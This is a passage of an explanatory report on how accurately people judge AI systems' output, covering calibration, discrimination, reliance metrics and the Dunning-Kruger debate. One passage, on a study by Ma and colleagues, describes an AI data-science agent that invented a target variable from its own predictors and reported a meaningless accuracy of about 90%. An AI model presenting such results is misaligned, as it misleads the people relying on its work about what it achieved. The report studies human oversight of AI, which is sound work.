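# How accurately people judge the performance of AI systems they work with

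## What people judge when they judge a partner's performance

Anyone who works with output from another person or a machine has to judge how good it is. Psychologists have long studied how accurately human teammates judge each other's work. The same question has arisen with the spread of AI systems that answer questions, draft documents and write code, because people who use these systems spend much of their time deciding what to do with the answers. In this report, the judge is the person who assesses the work, and the partner is the human or AI that produced it.

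Suppose a tax office clerk answers a hundred questions a week from the public. An AI drafts a reply to each, and she sends the draft, edits it or writes her own. Working alone, she would get 70 right and the AI would get 80.

Suppose a clerk is checking a hundred drafts written by an AI system, 80 of which are correct. Deciding whether a particular draft is correct is an item-level judgement. She also makes an overall judgement when she estimates how many of the hundred are correct. If she says 90, her estimate has a bias of plus ten points (estimate minus truth, so positive values are overestimates). A clerk can easily be good at one kind of judgement and bad at the other. She may know that exactly 80 drafts are correct but have no idea which 20 are wrong. Or she may catch every mistake in the drafts she reads closely and still be far off about the total, because she only reads closely when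 something looks odd.

She may also know where the AI is strong or weak, for example that it is nearly perfect on filing deadlines but poor on a relief whose rules changed in spring. Researchers call this a mental model, which *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines as an understanding of the system's strengths, weaknesses and the boundaries of its errors. *From Use to Oversight* (2026) summarises a study by Gero and colleagues of people playing a collaborative game with an AI. The players' beliefs about the AI divided in a similar way, into how it behaves overall, which topics it knows, and how it behaves in a single output. People seem to have trouble judging ability topic by topic. In earlier experiments described in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), participants tended to see AI agents as one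 unified intelligence even after evidence to the contrary. Ability can also vary within a single subject. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) reports that law professors who gave their final exams to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, and graded it on the same curve as their students, awarded marks from A+ down to B+.

Finally, people may judge the joint result, which is the number of correct replies that leave the office. This depends on what the clerk does with the AI's drafts as well as on the AI's own score. If she repairs half of the AI's mistakes and changes nothing else, the office reaches 90. If she keeps replacing good drafts with bad ones of her own, it can fall below the 80 that the AI would have managed without her. Even experienced people can misjudge the joint result. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) describes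 a 2025 experiment by the research organisation METR in which experienced software developers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster. They worked 19% more slowly, but still believed afterwards that they had saved time.

### Confidence that fits, and confidence that sorts

Suppose the clerk notes on each draft how sure she is that it is correct. Calibration is how closely her confidence matches the share of drafts that are correct. If she is well calibrated, about 80% of the drafts she marks "80% sure" are correct. Discrimination is how well her confidence separates correct drafts from incorrect ones. If 80 of 100 drafts are correct and she writes 80% on all of them, she is perfectly calibrated, but her notes are useless for finding the 20 incorrect ones. Someone could use her notes to find every error if she wrote 60% on each correct draft and 50% on each incorrect one, even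 though her calibration would be poor.

Simple averages can reveal poor calibration. The language models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reported 88% confidence in their answers on average, but got 79% right. Measuring discrimination requires comparing judgments of good and bad items. For *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI's assessments of teaching videos and asked experts how much they agreed with each assessment. Given one planted error and one correct output, the experts agreed less with the error 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

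### Who counts as skilled

The clerk's score of 70 out of 100 measures her task skill, which is how well she does the task alone. Studies often use a substitute, such as seniority (her job level or years of service), self-rated expertise (her own rating on a questionnaire), or AI literacy (her knowledge of how AI systems work and how to use them). She could have high AI literacy and still know little about tax.

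Convenient substitutes for measured performance, such as self-declared expertise, are often poor. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether "they" in a text refers to one person or several, online workers who called themselves experts in English scored 68.5%, and those who did not scored 69.0%. A group of local students scored 80.8%. The paper's explanation is that the recruitment site never made clear what "English language" expertise meant. That ambiguity excuses the workers, but it also makes the label a poor measure of their skill.

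Job level is not a very reliable guide to expertise. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a large technology company the same data-science task and the same AI agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Five of the eleven senior staff were classed as data-science novices, and two of the nine juniors were classed as experts. These classifications were based on self-report, using 28 questionnaire items about experience, frequency of use and confidence.

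The same problem affects AI literacy, which researchers measure both by asking people and by testing them. In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used both methods with 288 Taiwanese teachers in February 2025. They found only a low correlation between the results, and distinct groups of teachers who overrated and underrated themselves. In *Beyond AI Literacy*, Verí (2026) pooled three other comparisons and got a correlation of .055, with an uncertainty range that includes zero. All three came from one research programme, so the exact figure deserves little weight. Verí also warns that a person may know a great deal about AI and still rely on it poorly.

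Studies mean different things by "expert", so the word can mislead. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), experts are people who think they know a lot about personal finance. In medical studies, they are usually people with a particular specialty. If the first group ignores good advice and the second spots more errors, the findings don't contradict each other, and averaging them would make no sense. Self-ratings also introduce a confound. Wolczynski and colleagues argue, from earlier research, that confidence in one's own competence is the main reason people discount advice. A study that sorts people by that confidence could therefore find that "experts" discount help even if task skill had no effect.

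### Judgement, trust and reliance

A judgement is a belief about quality that can be checked against the correct answer. Trust is an attitude towards the partner, and reliance is whether the judge accepts, changes or rejects the partner's output. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, separate trust from reliance and use "appropriate reliance" only for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. Of the 22 studies in their review, 20 used novices, so this literature contains little evidence so far about skilled judges.

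People can be more confident in work they do with AI without the work being better. Ma and colleagues found that professionals who were more comfortable delegating to AI beforehand tended to be more confident in their output afterward (a rank correlation of 0.68), but graders did not find their work more complete or more valid. The study had only 20 participants, and the researchers stress that the finding needs follow-up. People also rely on AI they distrust. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) called AI "terrible at math" but used it anyway because nobody else was available at two in the morning.

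An older experiment shows the gap between judging advice and relying on it. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed chest X-rays with diagnostic advice to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine. Human experts wrote all of the advice, some of it deliberately wrong, and the researchers labelled it as coming from either an AI or a radiologist. No AI system took part, so the results concern how physicians respond to labelled advice, not to a real system's output. Radiologists rated wrong advice about one point lower than accurate advice, while the other physicians, who read X-rays less often, rated it only 0.4 points lower. Yet wrong advice hurt both groups' diagnoses about equally. Radiologists did 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the others did 38% better. Among radiologists, 28% gave a wrong diagnosis every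 time the advice was wrong, compared with 42% of the other physicians.

The same thing happened with a real AI in *EduPanel*. The experts noticed many planted errors, but they revised only 21% of their own ratings after seeing an error, compared with 17% after seeing a correct output.

A clerk who sends out a wrong draft may have believed it, or she may have doubted it but had people waiting at the counter. Rejection is just as hard to interpret. In the experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, perceived experts accepted less and less advice over successive decisions, although all of it was sound. The researchers attributed this to the effort of repeatedly reconciling the AI's view with one's own. If a study records only what people accept, its readers can't tell whether people rejected advice because they were tired or because they didn't believe it.

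### What a wrong estimate costs

Qi and Wang built a mathematical model of a worker who sets up a project, lets an AI attempt it and then chooses how long to review the result. A hypothetical example using their equations shows what happens when the worker misjudges the AI. She has 100 hours, each project takes two hours to set up, and the AI succeeds half the time. An hour of review repairs a failed attempt 63% of the time.

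| What the worker believes about the AI | Review per project | Projects finished | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It succeeds half the time (true) | 35 minutes | 39 | 28 | 11 |
| It succeeds two times in three | none | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| It almost never succeeds | 90 minutes | 28–29 | 25 | 3 |

The overestimator and the underestimator end up with the same number of good projects, but the overestimator also sends out 25 bad ones that someone else has to discover later, while the underestimator wastes her own time. Which error is worse depends on how much harm a bad project causes after it is sent out. Qi and Wang also derive that when workers overestimate the AI, buying a more capable one can lower joint output over some range of capability, because people reduce their effort faster than the AI improves.

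*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a well-known real case of overestimation. On a task outside GPT-4's strengths, business consultants who used the model were 19 percentage points less accurate than those who didn't, but their answers looked better. Underestimation is less likely to be recorded, because people rarely report good advice that was ignored. But in two experiments that *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) compares, people kept giving weight to their own first assessment even though the AI was often more accurate than human decision makers.

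Clinical records from Kenya suggest that people in one workplace may both ignore good AI advice and follow harmful advice. Physicians reviewed 1,469 encounters from July to September 2024 for *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*. The AI's guidance fitted local guidelines 99% of the time, but clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of encounters. The AI also made harmful recommendations in 115 encounters, and 67 of these reached the final notes. The records show only what clinicians did, and some of the unchanged notes were presumably fine already.

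### When the partner is better than the judge

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, April 2026) reported the first documented perfect score by a language model on the admission test for American law schools. Very few people who might ask a model for help with such questions could match that score.

A stronger partner makes fewer errors, but it also makes the judge's own disagreement, one of her best tools for spotting those errors, less reliable. The clerk from the earlier example is right on 70 questions in 100. If her mistakes and the AI's are independent, and the AI is right on only 60, then on average she alone is right on 28 questions and the AI alone is right on 18, so she should lean towards her own answer when they disagree. With an AI that is right on 95, those numbers become 3.5 and 28.5, and when she disagrees with it, she is mostly the one who is wrong.

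According to a Russian technology-news report, *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished research-level problems in theoretical physics. The researchers at first marked several of its correct answers as errors, then consulted other experts and found the flaws in their own solutions.

The clerk can't simply defer to the AI either. Hong (2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. So the clerk still has to know which kind of question she is looking at.

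### Three expectations about skill

Skilled people may judge better because they can check the work. A clerk who can work out the tax herself can compare the draft with her own answer. This is close to the dual-burden account in psychology, the claim that people need the same knowledge to do a task and to recognise when someone has done it well. It is also the common view among people who write about AI at work. Oversight backed by domain expertise was the competency that came up most often in the studies behind *What Does It Take to Research with AI?* (2026). *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) gives the example of a medical answer that a novice might judge by its tone or length, while a clinician would check whether it gets the urgency right, but this claim about what experts do isn't backed by measurement.

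But people who can check a partner's work may not do so. Under time pressure, everyone may rely on the same surface signs, such as a fluent answer or an impressive number, and then task skill would make no difference. Ma and colleagues set a task that could mislead people in this way. Participants had to predict which employees would leave a company, using data that didn't record who had left. Without intervention, the AI agent made up that record from the same variables it then used for prediction, and reported a meaningless accuracy of about 90%. Of the 15 notebooks with a trained model, 11 contained this flaw. Two experts and no novices noticed the circularity in their own models, so expertise helped a little.

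Skilled people may also judge a partner's performance less accurately because they discount help. Wolczynski and colleagues cite earlier findings that experienced radiologists more often ignore correct AI advice, and that professional forecasters lose accuracy by giving algorithms too little weight. In the X-ray experiment, radiologists rated advice about half a point lower when it was labeled as coming from AI, while the other physicians' ratings did not differ significantly.

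The same radiologists were also better than the other group at telling sound advice from unsound. A judge can rank the drafts correctly and still rate them all too low, so skill could improve a person's discrimination while worsening their bias.

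## How the accuracy of these judgements is measured

Suppose an AI answers ten questions and gets seven right. Two people, A and B, estimate how likely each answer is to be correct. A gives every answer 70%. B gives each of the seven correct answers 90% and each of the three incorrect ones 50%.

Judge B is more useful, because a colleague who rechecks the answers she rated at 50% will find every mistake. Yet on two of the four measures below, only Judge A gets a perfect score.

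| Measure | Judge A | Judge B | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0 | +0.08 | 0 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.082 | 0 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

In the formulas that follow, pᵢ is the probability a judge gives to answer i, xᵢ is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and n is the number of answers.

### Bias and absolute error

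Bias is the judge's average confidence minus the share of answers that are correct:

bias = (1/n) Σ pᵢ − (1/n) Σ xᵢ

Judge B's average is 78%, so her bias is +0.08. Her overall judgement may have a different bias. If asked how many of the ten were correct, she might well say seven.

Errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average bias. If one judge thinks an AI gets 60 answers in 100 right, another thinks it gets all 100, and the truth is 80, their average bias is zero. Absolute error ignores the sign:

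absolute error = |estimate − actual|

One way to measure these judgements is to subtract the AI's actual score from the score a person estimated. The average of these differences shows whether people overestimate or underestimate the AI overall, but errors in opposite directions cancel out. If one person guesses 20 points too high and another guesses 20 points too low, the average is zero. The mean absolute error, which ignores direction, is 20 points. It doesn't show whether the guesses were too high or too low, so a study needs both figures. Neither figure shows which of the AI's answers a person doubted.

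Measured accuracy also depends on which question people are asked. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble with Overconfidence*, distinguish three errors that researchers had all called overconfidence: overestimating one's score, overrating oneself relative to others, and being too sure that one's estimate is exact. On difficult tasks people overestimate their scores but wrongly believe they did worse than others, and on easy tasks both errors reverse. These findings are about self-assessment, but researchers studying AI partners must also choose whether to ask how many answers the AI got right or whether it is better than most people. A person could overestimate the AI's score while underestimating how it compares with people.

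### Calibration error and the Brier score

To compute calibration error, researchers group the answers by stated confidence and compare each group's confidence with its share of correct answers. If group k has nₖ answers, confidence pₖ and a share oₖ correct, then

calibration error = Σ (nₖ/n) |pₖ − oₖ|

Judge B gave seven answers a 90% chance of being correct, and all seven were. She gave the other three a 50% chance, and none were correct, so her error is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.22. Judge A's error is zero, even though her ratings don't separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

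Calibration error also depends on how the answers are grouped. Judge B's falls to 0.08 if all ten of her answers go into one group. Small samples also distort the measure. If an AI is right 70% of the time, it will get exactly seven out of ten only about 27% of the time, so a judge who correctly says 70% will usually appear slightly miscalibrated.

The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

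Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

A lower score is better. Judge A scores (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49)/10 = 0.21, and Judge B scores (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.25)/10 = 0.082.

Squaring the distance between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not) means that judges can expect the lowest, and therefore best, score when they report what they believe. A judge who believes an answer is 70% likely to be correct expects a score of 0.21 if she writes 70%, and 0.30 if she writes 100%. If researchers averaged the unsquared distances instead, she would expect 0.42 for the honest answer and 0.30 for the exaggerated one.

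The Brier score splits into three parts, where o is the overall share of correct answers:

miscalibration = Σ (nₖ/n) (pₖ − oₖ)²

resolution = Σ (nₖ/n) (oₖ − o)²

uncertainty = o(1 − o)

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Resolution is high when the judge puts correct and incorrect answers into different groups. For Judge A the sum is 0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21. For Judge B it is 0.082 − 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.082. She separates correct from incorrect answers perfectly, which makes up for her poor calibration.

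Uncertainty depends only on the AI, which makes raw Brier scores hard to compare across AI partners. Someone who writes 95% on every answer from an AI that is right 95% of the time scores 0.0475, which is better than Judge B's score, without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Scores are easier to compare as 1 − Brier/uncertainty, which is 0 for Judge A, 0.61 for Judge B and 0 for the person who always writes 95%.

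A real system came close to Judge A's position. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini answer questions on subjects ranging from general knowledge to spotting deception, and report its confidence. After they adjusted the reported confidence to fit the share of answers that were correct, it had a Brier score of 0.174. GPT-5-mini was right on 69% of the main test questions, and an AI with that accuracy that always reported 69% confidence would score 0.214. GPT-5-mini's confidence looked much the same on correct and incorrect answers. When the researchers used it, together with people's own confidence, to decide which questions to hand to people, accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%. Better confidence scores couldn't have raised accuracy much, because people were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of the questions.

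### Telling right answers from wrong ones

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, measures discrimination alone. Take every possible pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, and count how often the judge was more confident in the correct one:

AUC = (pairs ranked correctly + half the ties) / all pairs

The AI's ten answers make 7 × 3 = 21 such pairs. Judge B ranks all 21 correctly. Judge A ties on all of them, so her AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing. The experts' result in *EduPanel* corresponds to an AUC of about 0.77.

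AUC does not measure calibration. It is also imprecise when the AI makes few mistakes. If 95 of 100 answers are correct, AUC depends heavily on how the judge rated the five wrong ones.

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, warn against confusing this AUC with the one that machine-learning papers usually report. For an X-ray system, the usual AUC measures how well the system separates sick patients from healthy ones, while this one measures how well someone separates the system's correct readings from its incorrect ones. A system can do well on one and badly on the other.

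Often a judge only accepts or rejects each answer. If accuracy is measured by counting the right decisions, the result depends heavily on how lenient the judge is. Suppose 80 of 100 drafts are correct. A clerk who accepts 84% of the correct drafts and 50% of the incorrect ones makes 77 right decisions. A clerk who accepts 69% of the correct drafts and 31% of the incorrect ones makes 69. A clerk who accepts every draft without reading it makes 80.

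Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates leniency from discrimination:

d′ = z(share of correct answers accepted) − z(share of incorrect answers accepted)

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The first two clerks both have a d′ of about 1 and differ only in leniency. The clerk who accepts everything shows no discrimination.

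The formula for d′ assumes that the judge's impressions of correct and incorrect answers follow two bell curves of equal width. It gives a perfect judge an infinite d′, so researchers have to adjust shares of 0% or 100% first. Because it uses only yes-or-no decisions, it doesn't measure how sure the judge was.

When the bell-curve assumption holds, AUC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ converts a position on the bell curve into the share of the curve below it. Li and Steyvers apply this relation to an AI's own confidence scores and calculate how much accuracy a person gains by using them. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time, an AI is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If the AI's confidence is useless, the person should always accept its answer, and the pair is right 70% of the time. If its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with a d′ of 1, their formula gives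 75%, and with a d′ of 2 it gives 81%. The same algebra applies whatever the source of the signal, so a person's own sense of which answers look wrong would be just as useful at the same d′, provided she knew how far to trust it.

When people judge their own answers, discrimination gets mixed up with task skill. Someone with a firm grasp of a subject has fewer borderline cases, so her right and wrong answers are easier to tell apart even if she has no special insight into herself. Meta-d′ is an attempt to remove this advantage. Researchers take a person's confidence ratings and work out how high a d′ on the task itself someone with perfect insight would need in order to produce them. There is no short formula, so a computer finds the best-fitting value. Dividing by the person's real d′ gives a measure of efficiency:

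M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

If a person's d′ on a task is 2 and her meta-d′ is 1.2, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0.6, which means that her confidence reflects only part of the information behind her answers. The ratio becomes erratic when d′ is near zero, so it is least reliable for the least skilled people. Estimating it also requires many answers per person. It doesn't apply straightforwardly to judgements of a partner, because d′ is calculated from the judge's own answers while her confidence is about the partner's.

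### The objection to the Dunning–Kruger curve

The most famous evidence that skill and judgement go together is a 1999 graph by the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning. They sorted people by test score and found that the lowest scorers overestimated themselves most, while the highest scorers slightly underestimated themselves.

A graph like that can appear even if nobody can tell how well they did. Suppose four people score 20, 40, 60 and 80, and all of them guess 50. Their errors are +30, +10, −10 and −30. If they all think they are a bit better than average and guess 60, the errors become +40, +20, 0 and −20, which is very close to the famous pattern. The lowest scorer has the largest error only because that score is furthest from the common guess.

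Luck can produce the same pattern, through what statisticians call regression to the mean. If everyone taking a 20-question test has a 50% chance of getting each question right and expects to score 10, the bottom quarter will still average about 7 by chance, and the top quarter about 13. The bottom quarter will look overconfident and the top quarter underconfident, even though they are all equally skilled and made the same reasonable guess.

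Joachim Krueger (not Justin Kruger) and Mueller made this objection in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002). They repeated the experiment, tested several skills that might explain the pattern, and found no evidence that any of them did. Once they statistically removed either regression or people's general tendency to rate themselves above average, the errors of low and high scorers were no longer asymmetrical.

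Kruger and Dunning reanalysed their data and replied that regression to the mean couldn't adequately explain the results, as Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) recount in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*. Later work from Kruger and Dunning's side of the debate corrected for measurement error and still favoured their account.

Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, proposed tests that don't rely on the graph. If unskilled people have less insight, their self-estimates should scatter more widely around the trend line, and the line should bend. Among 929 members of the public who rated their own intelligence and then took a reasoning test, the scatter was about equal at all score levels and the line was essentially straight.

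Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, argues that this result may come from how the researchers scored the self-ratings. Participants rated themselves relative to other people on a 25-point scale, and the researchers converted the ratings to IQ points in equal steps from 40 to 160. A rating of 20 became an IQ of 135, which only one person in a hundred reaches. Hiller thinks that someone who chooses 20 out of 25 probably means "better than about 80% of people", which is an IQ of about 112. If so, the conversion would exaggerate the errors of people at the top and shrink those of people at the bottom, hiding the difference the researchers were looking for. Hiller hasn't shown that participants understood the scale this way, and he accepts that his objection doesn't undermine the logic of the tests. He recommends asking people for a percentile or a score, which would need no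 conversion.

In the most direct attempt to settle the matter, Jansen and colleagues first simulated people who knew exactly which questions they had got right. These simulated people combined that evidence with their earlier beliefs about themselves, as a sensible person would, and those beliefs pulled every estimate towards the middle. Low scorers therefore still overestimated themselves and high scorers underestimated themselves, which produced a mild version of the curve. This strengthens the critics' case, because the curve alone doesn't show that low scorers are bad at recognising mistakes.

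Their model has a number for that ability. If q is the chance that someone of a given believed ability gets a question right, then

chance of believing she was right = (1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q)

where ε is the chance that she is mistaken about her own answer. At ε = 0 she always knows, and at ε = 0.5 she is guessing. In one version of the model everyone has the same ε, and in the other it falls as the score rises, which is what Kruger and Dunning claimed. The two versions differ mainly for very high and very low scorers, so the researchers needed far more people than earlier studies had used. They gave Kruger and Dunning's grammar test to 3,515 people online and their logic test to 3,543.

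The version in which low scorers are worse at recognising mistakes fitted better on both tests, with strong statistical evidence. But the difference it implies isn't huge. Between someone with no correct answers and someone with full marks, ε falls from 0.45 to 0.35 in the grammar test and from 0.50 to 0.35 in the logic test. Even the best performers would misjudge roughly a third of their own answers. The evidence is also indirect, because the researchers inferred ε from people's estimates of their total scores and didn't ask about each answer. Kruger and Dunning were probably right that low scorers have less insight, but the graph makes the difference look much larger than it is.

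### Why judging someone else is a cleaner test

In a self-assessment study, the error is a person's guess g minus her score s, and the graph plots this error against s again. The score is on both axes. If the guesses have nothing to do with the scores, then

covariance(g − s, s) = −variance(s)

This is always negative, so low scorers will appear to overestimate themselves whatever anyone was thinking.

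Now let the same people judge a partner whose score is t. The judge's skill s comes from her own test, but her error is g − t, and t is the same for everyone. If the guesses have nothing to do with skill,

covariance(g − t, s) = covariance(g, s) = 0

If four judges with scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 all guess that the partner got 50, they are all wrong by the same amount, so the line plotting their errors against their own scores is flat. A slope in such a study is therefore evidence that judges' own scores are related to how they judge the partner. In a self-assessment study, a slope may appear only because each judge's error is calculated by subtracting their own score from their guess.

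If researchers measure a judge's skill on the same questions that the partner answered, a lucky guess counts twice, because it raises the judge's score and also leads her to approve the partner's correct answer. Using separate questions solves this. A short, noisy skill test will make any real relationship with skill look weaker than it is. If the study includes several partners and everyone guesses the average score for each, people will seem to overrate the bad partners and underrate the good ones, which produces the same curve as before when the results are plotted against the partner's score.

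### When people assume the AI is as good as they are

Even a real slope can be misleading. Suppose people simply assume that the AI does as well as they do, which is projection in its purest form. (Whether people actually do this is a matter for a later section.) Their errors, in percentage points, would then be:

| Judge's own score | Error about an AI that scores 90% | Error about an AI that scores 60% |
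|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | +30 |
| 60% | −30 | 0 |

If a skilled person always estimates that an AI scores 90%, and a less skilled person always estimates 60%, neither needs to look at the AI's work, but one of them can still appear to be the better judge. A researcher who tests them only with an AI that scores 90% will conclude that skilled people judge AI better, while one who uses only an AI that scores 60% will conclude the opposite, even though both have sound data. With an AI that scores 75%, both judges are off by 15 points, so a researcher who looks only at absolute error will report that skill makes no difference.

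People who assume an AI performs about as well as they do will look accurate whenever its level is near their own. As models improve, the people who look accurate will change from weak performers to strong ones, even if nobody has become better at judging AI. This matters when comparing older and newer studies.

The remedy is to vary the AI's quality independently of the judge's skill, by giving strong and weak judges both strong and weak partners. Researchers can then fit

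estimate = a + b × (judge's own score) + c × (AI's actual score)

Someone who only projects has b = 1 and c = 0, while someone who tracks the AI perfectly has b = 0 and c = 1. A study with a single AI can't estimate c, because the AI's score never changes.

This coincidence is less likely to affect judgements of individual answers. Suppose every question has two options, and a judge approves the AI's answer whenever it matches her own. If her mistakes are independent of the AI's, a judge who is right 90% of the time approves 90% of its correct answers and 10% of its incorrect ones, giving a d′ of about 2.6. For a judge who is right 60% of the time, d′ is about 0.5. Neither figure depends on how accurate the AI is. To test whether skilled people judge better, it is therefore safer to measure how well they tell correct answers from incorrect ones than how accurately they make a single overall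 estimate.

### What reliance rates leave out

Many experiments on people and AI record only reliance. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives two of the usual measures:

agreement fraction = final decisions that match the AI / all decisions

switch fraction = decisions changed to match the AI / decisions where the two first disagreed

Neither measure accounts for whether the AI was right. Suppose two clerks each review 100 drafts, 80 of which are correct, and each clerk accepts 80. They have the same agreement fraction even if one accepts exactly the 80 correct drafts and the other picks at random, accepting 64 correct drafts and 16 incorrect ones.

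Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a better pair of measures. The judge answers first, then sees the AI's advice, then gives a final answer. Only cases in which one of them was right and the other wrong count:

relative AI reliance = cases where she switched to the AI's correct answer / cases where she was wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = cases where she kept her correct answer / cases where she was right and the AI was wrong

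Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether a person who ends up with the same answer relied on the AI or on their own judgement. Their measures, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, don't count cases where both are wrong and the person doesn't change their answer, but ten of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use a definition that counts such cases as over-reliance.

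The two measures are only informative together, because ignoring all advice gives perfect relative self-reliance and accepting all of it gives perfect relative AI reliance. For someone who switches to the AI's answer at random, the two add up to 1, so the useful measure is how far their sum exceeds 1.

Schemmer and colleagues' experiment introducing the measures shows how easy they are to misread. The researchers asked 200 people online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from a support vector machine, an older and much simpler kind of classifier than today's language models. They chose the reviews so that the advice was right half the time. Without explanations, relative self-reliance was 72%, which the researchers took as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But relative AI reliance was 30%, so people also kept their own answer in 70% of the cases where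 the AI was right and they were wrong. The two measures add up to 1.01, which indicates almost no discrimination, because people kept their first answer about equally often whether it was right or wrong. When the AI highlighted the words behind its advice, relative AI reliance rose to 39% and relative self-reliance barely changed, a modest improvement that brought the sum to 1.08.

People can get better at accepting correct AI advice while getting worse at keeping their own correct answers. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who were shown examples as explanations switched to correct advice more often than people who were shown which features the AI had used, but they kept their own correct answers less often. Relative AI reliance measures only the switches to correct advice, so on its own it would have shown an improvement.

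Skilled and unskilled judges are also hard to compare because they get different questions wrong. If the AI is right 80% of the time and mistakes are again independent, a clerk who scores 70% will be wrong where the AI is right on 24 questions in 100. A colleague who scores 90% will be in that position on only 8, all of them questions that an expert got wrong. If she switches to the AI's answer less often than the clerk does, she may be stubborn, or her questions may be harder.

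*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) sets out a common definition of "appropriate reliance", which is agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. If this is measured as a single score and the AI is usually right, people can raise their score just by agreeing more. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and people accept 70% of its answers at random. They act appropriately in 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62 cases out of 100. If they accept 80% at random, the figure rises to 68, although their judgement hasn't improved.

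In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but the paper warns against concluding that people got better at telling correct advice from incorrect. Explanations' effect on whether people followed the advice didn't differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice.

Sensible decisions can also count against the judge under this definition. Suppose an AI is right in 95 of 100 cases and the judge has no way to spot its mistakes. She should accept everything, but the five mistakes she accepts will count against her.

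The accuracy of people's final answers, a measure Raees and Papangelis found in 16 of the 22 studies, doesn't show how well people judge the AI either. Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two likeliest answers to questions on which the model had low confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, but most of the gain came on questions where the AI's suggestions were correct. Where the AI was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. People mostly did better by taking good advice, and there is little evidence that they got better at catching bad advice.

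Asking people how much they rely on an AI is easier than observing it, but their answers are a rough guide even to their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance had a correlation of 0.425 with how often people followed the AI's recommendations, which means it accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they did so.

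Self-reported calibration measures the accuracy of people's judgements even less directly. In *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) surveyed 342 people in South Korea in May and June 2026. Each chose an AI system they had used and rated, among other things, whether their trust matched its performance. People who trusted their system more also tended to say that their trust was well calibrated. But Rehman did not measure how well the systems performed, so someone who was sure that a bad system deserved their complete trust would get a high calibration score. Rehman states that the ratings describe perceived calibration, which may differ from actual calibration.

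## Whether skilled people judge other people better

*Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) illustrates the dual-burden account with grammar. Someone who thinks "between you and I" is correct will write it, and will also miss it when checking someone else's letter. The account is best known as an explanation of why weak performers overrate themselves, but Kruger and Dunning meant it to cover judgements of other people too.

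This account applies only where doing the task and judging it take the same knowledge. People who can't bake a soufflé can still see that one has collapsed. Dunning (2011), in *The Dunning–Kruger Effect*, adds that people claim more ability than they have only when they know enough to put together a plausible answer. For example, many football fans think they could manage the team, but hardly anyone would offer to perform heart surgery. The account therefore predicts that people will judge worst in subjects where wrong answers look reasonable to those who know a little.

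### Grading other students' grammar tests

Kruger and Dunning gave 84 Cornell students a 20-question grammar test. Each question showed a sentence with one part underlined, and students could keep that part as it was or choose one of four rewordings. Four to six weeks later, the researchers invited back the 19 students in the top quarter, who had averaged 16.4, and the 17 in the bottom quarter, who had averaged 9.2. All of them came. Each student received five other students' tests and estimated how many questions each test-taker had got right. The five tests had the same average and spread as the whole group's, and the students grading them knew this.

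The researchers then correlated each grader's five marks with the five true scores. The average correlation was 0.66 for the strong students and 0.37 for the weak ones. If marks and scores roughly follow bell curves, a correlation r can be converted into the chance of putting two tests in the right order:

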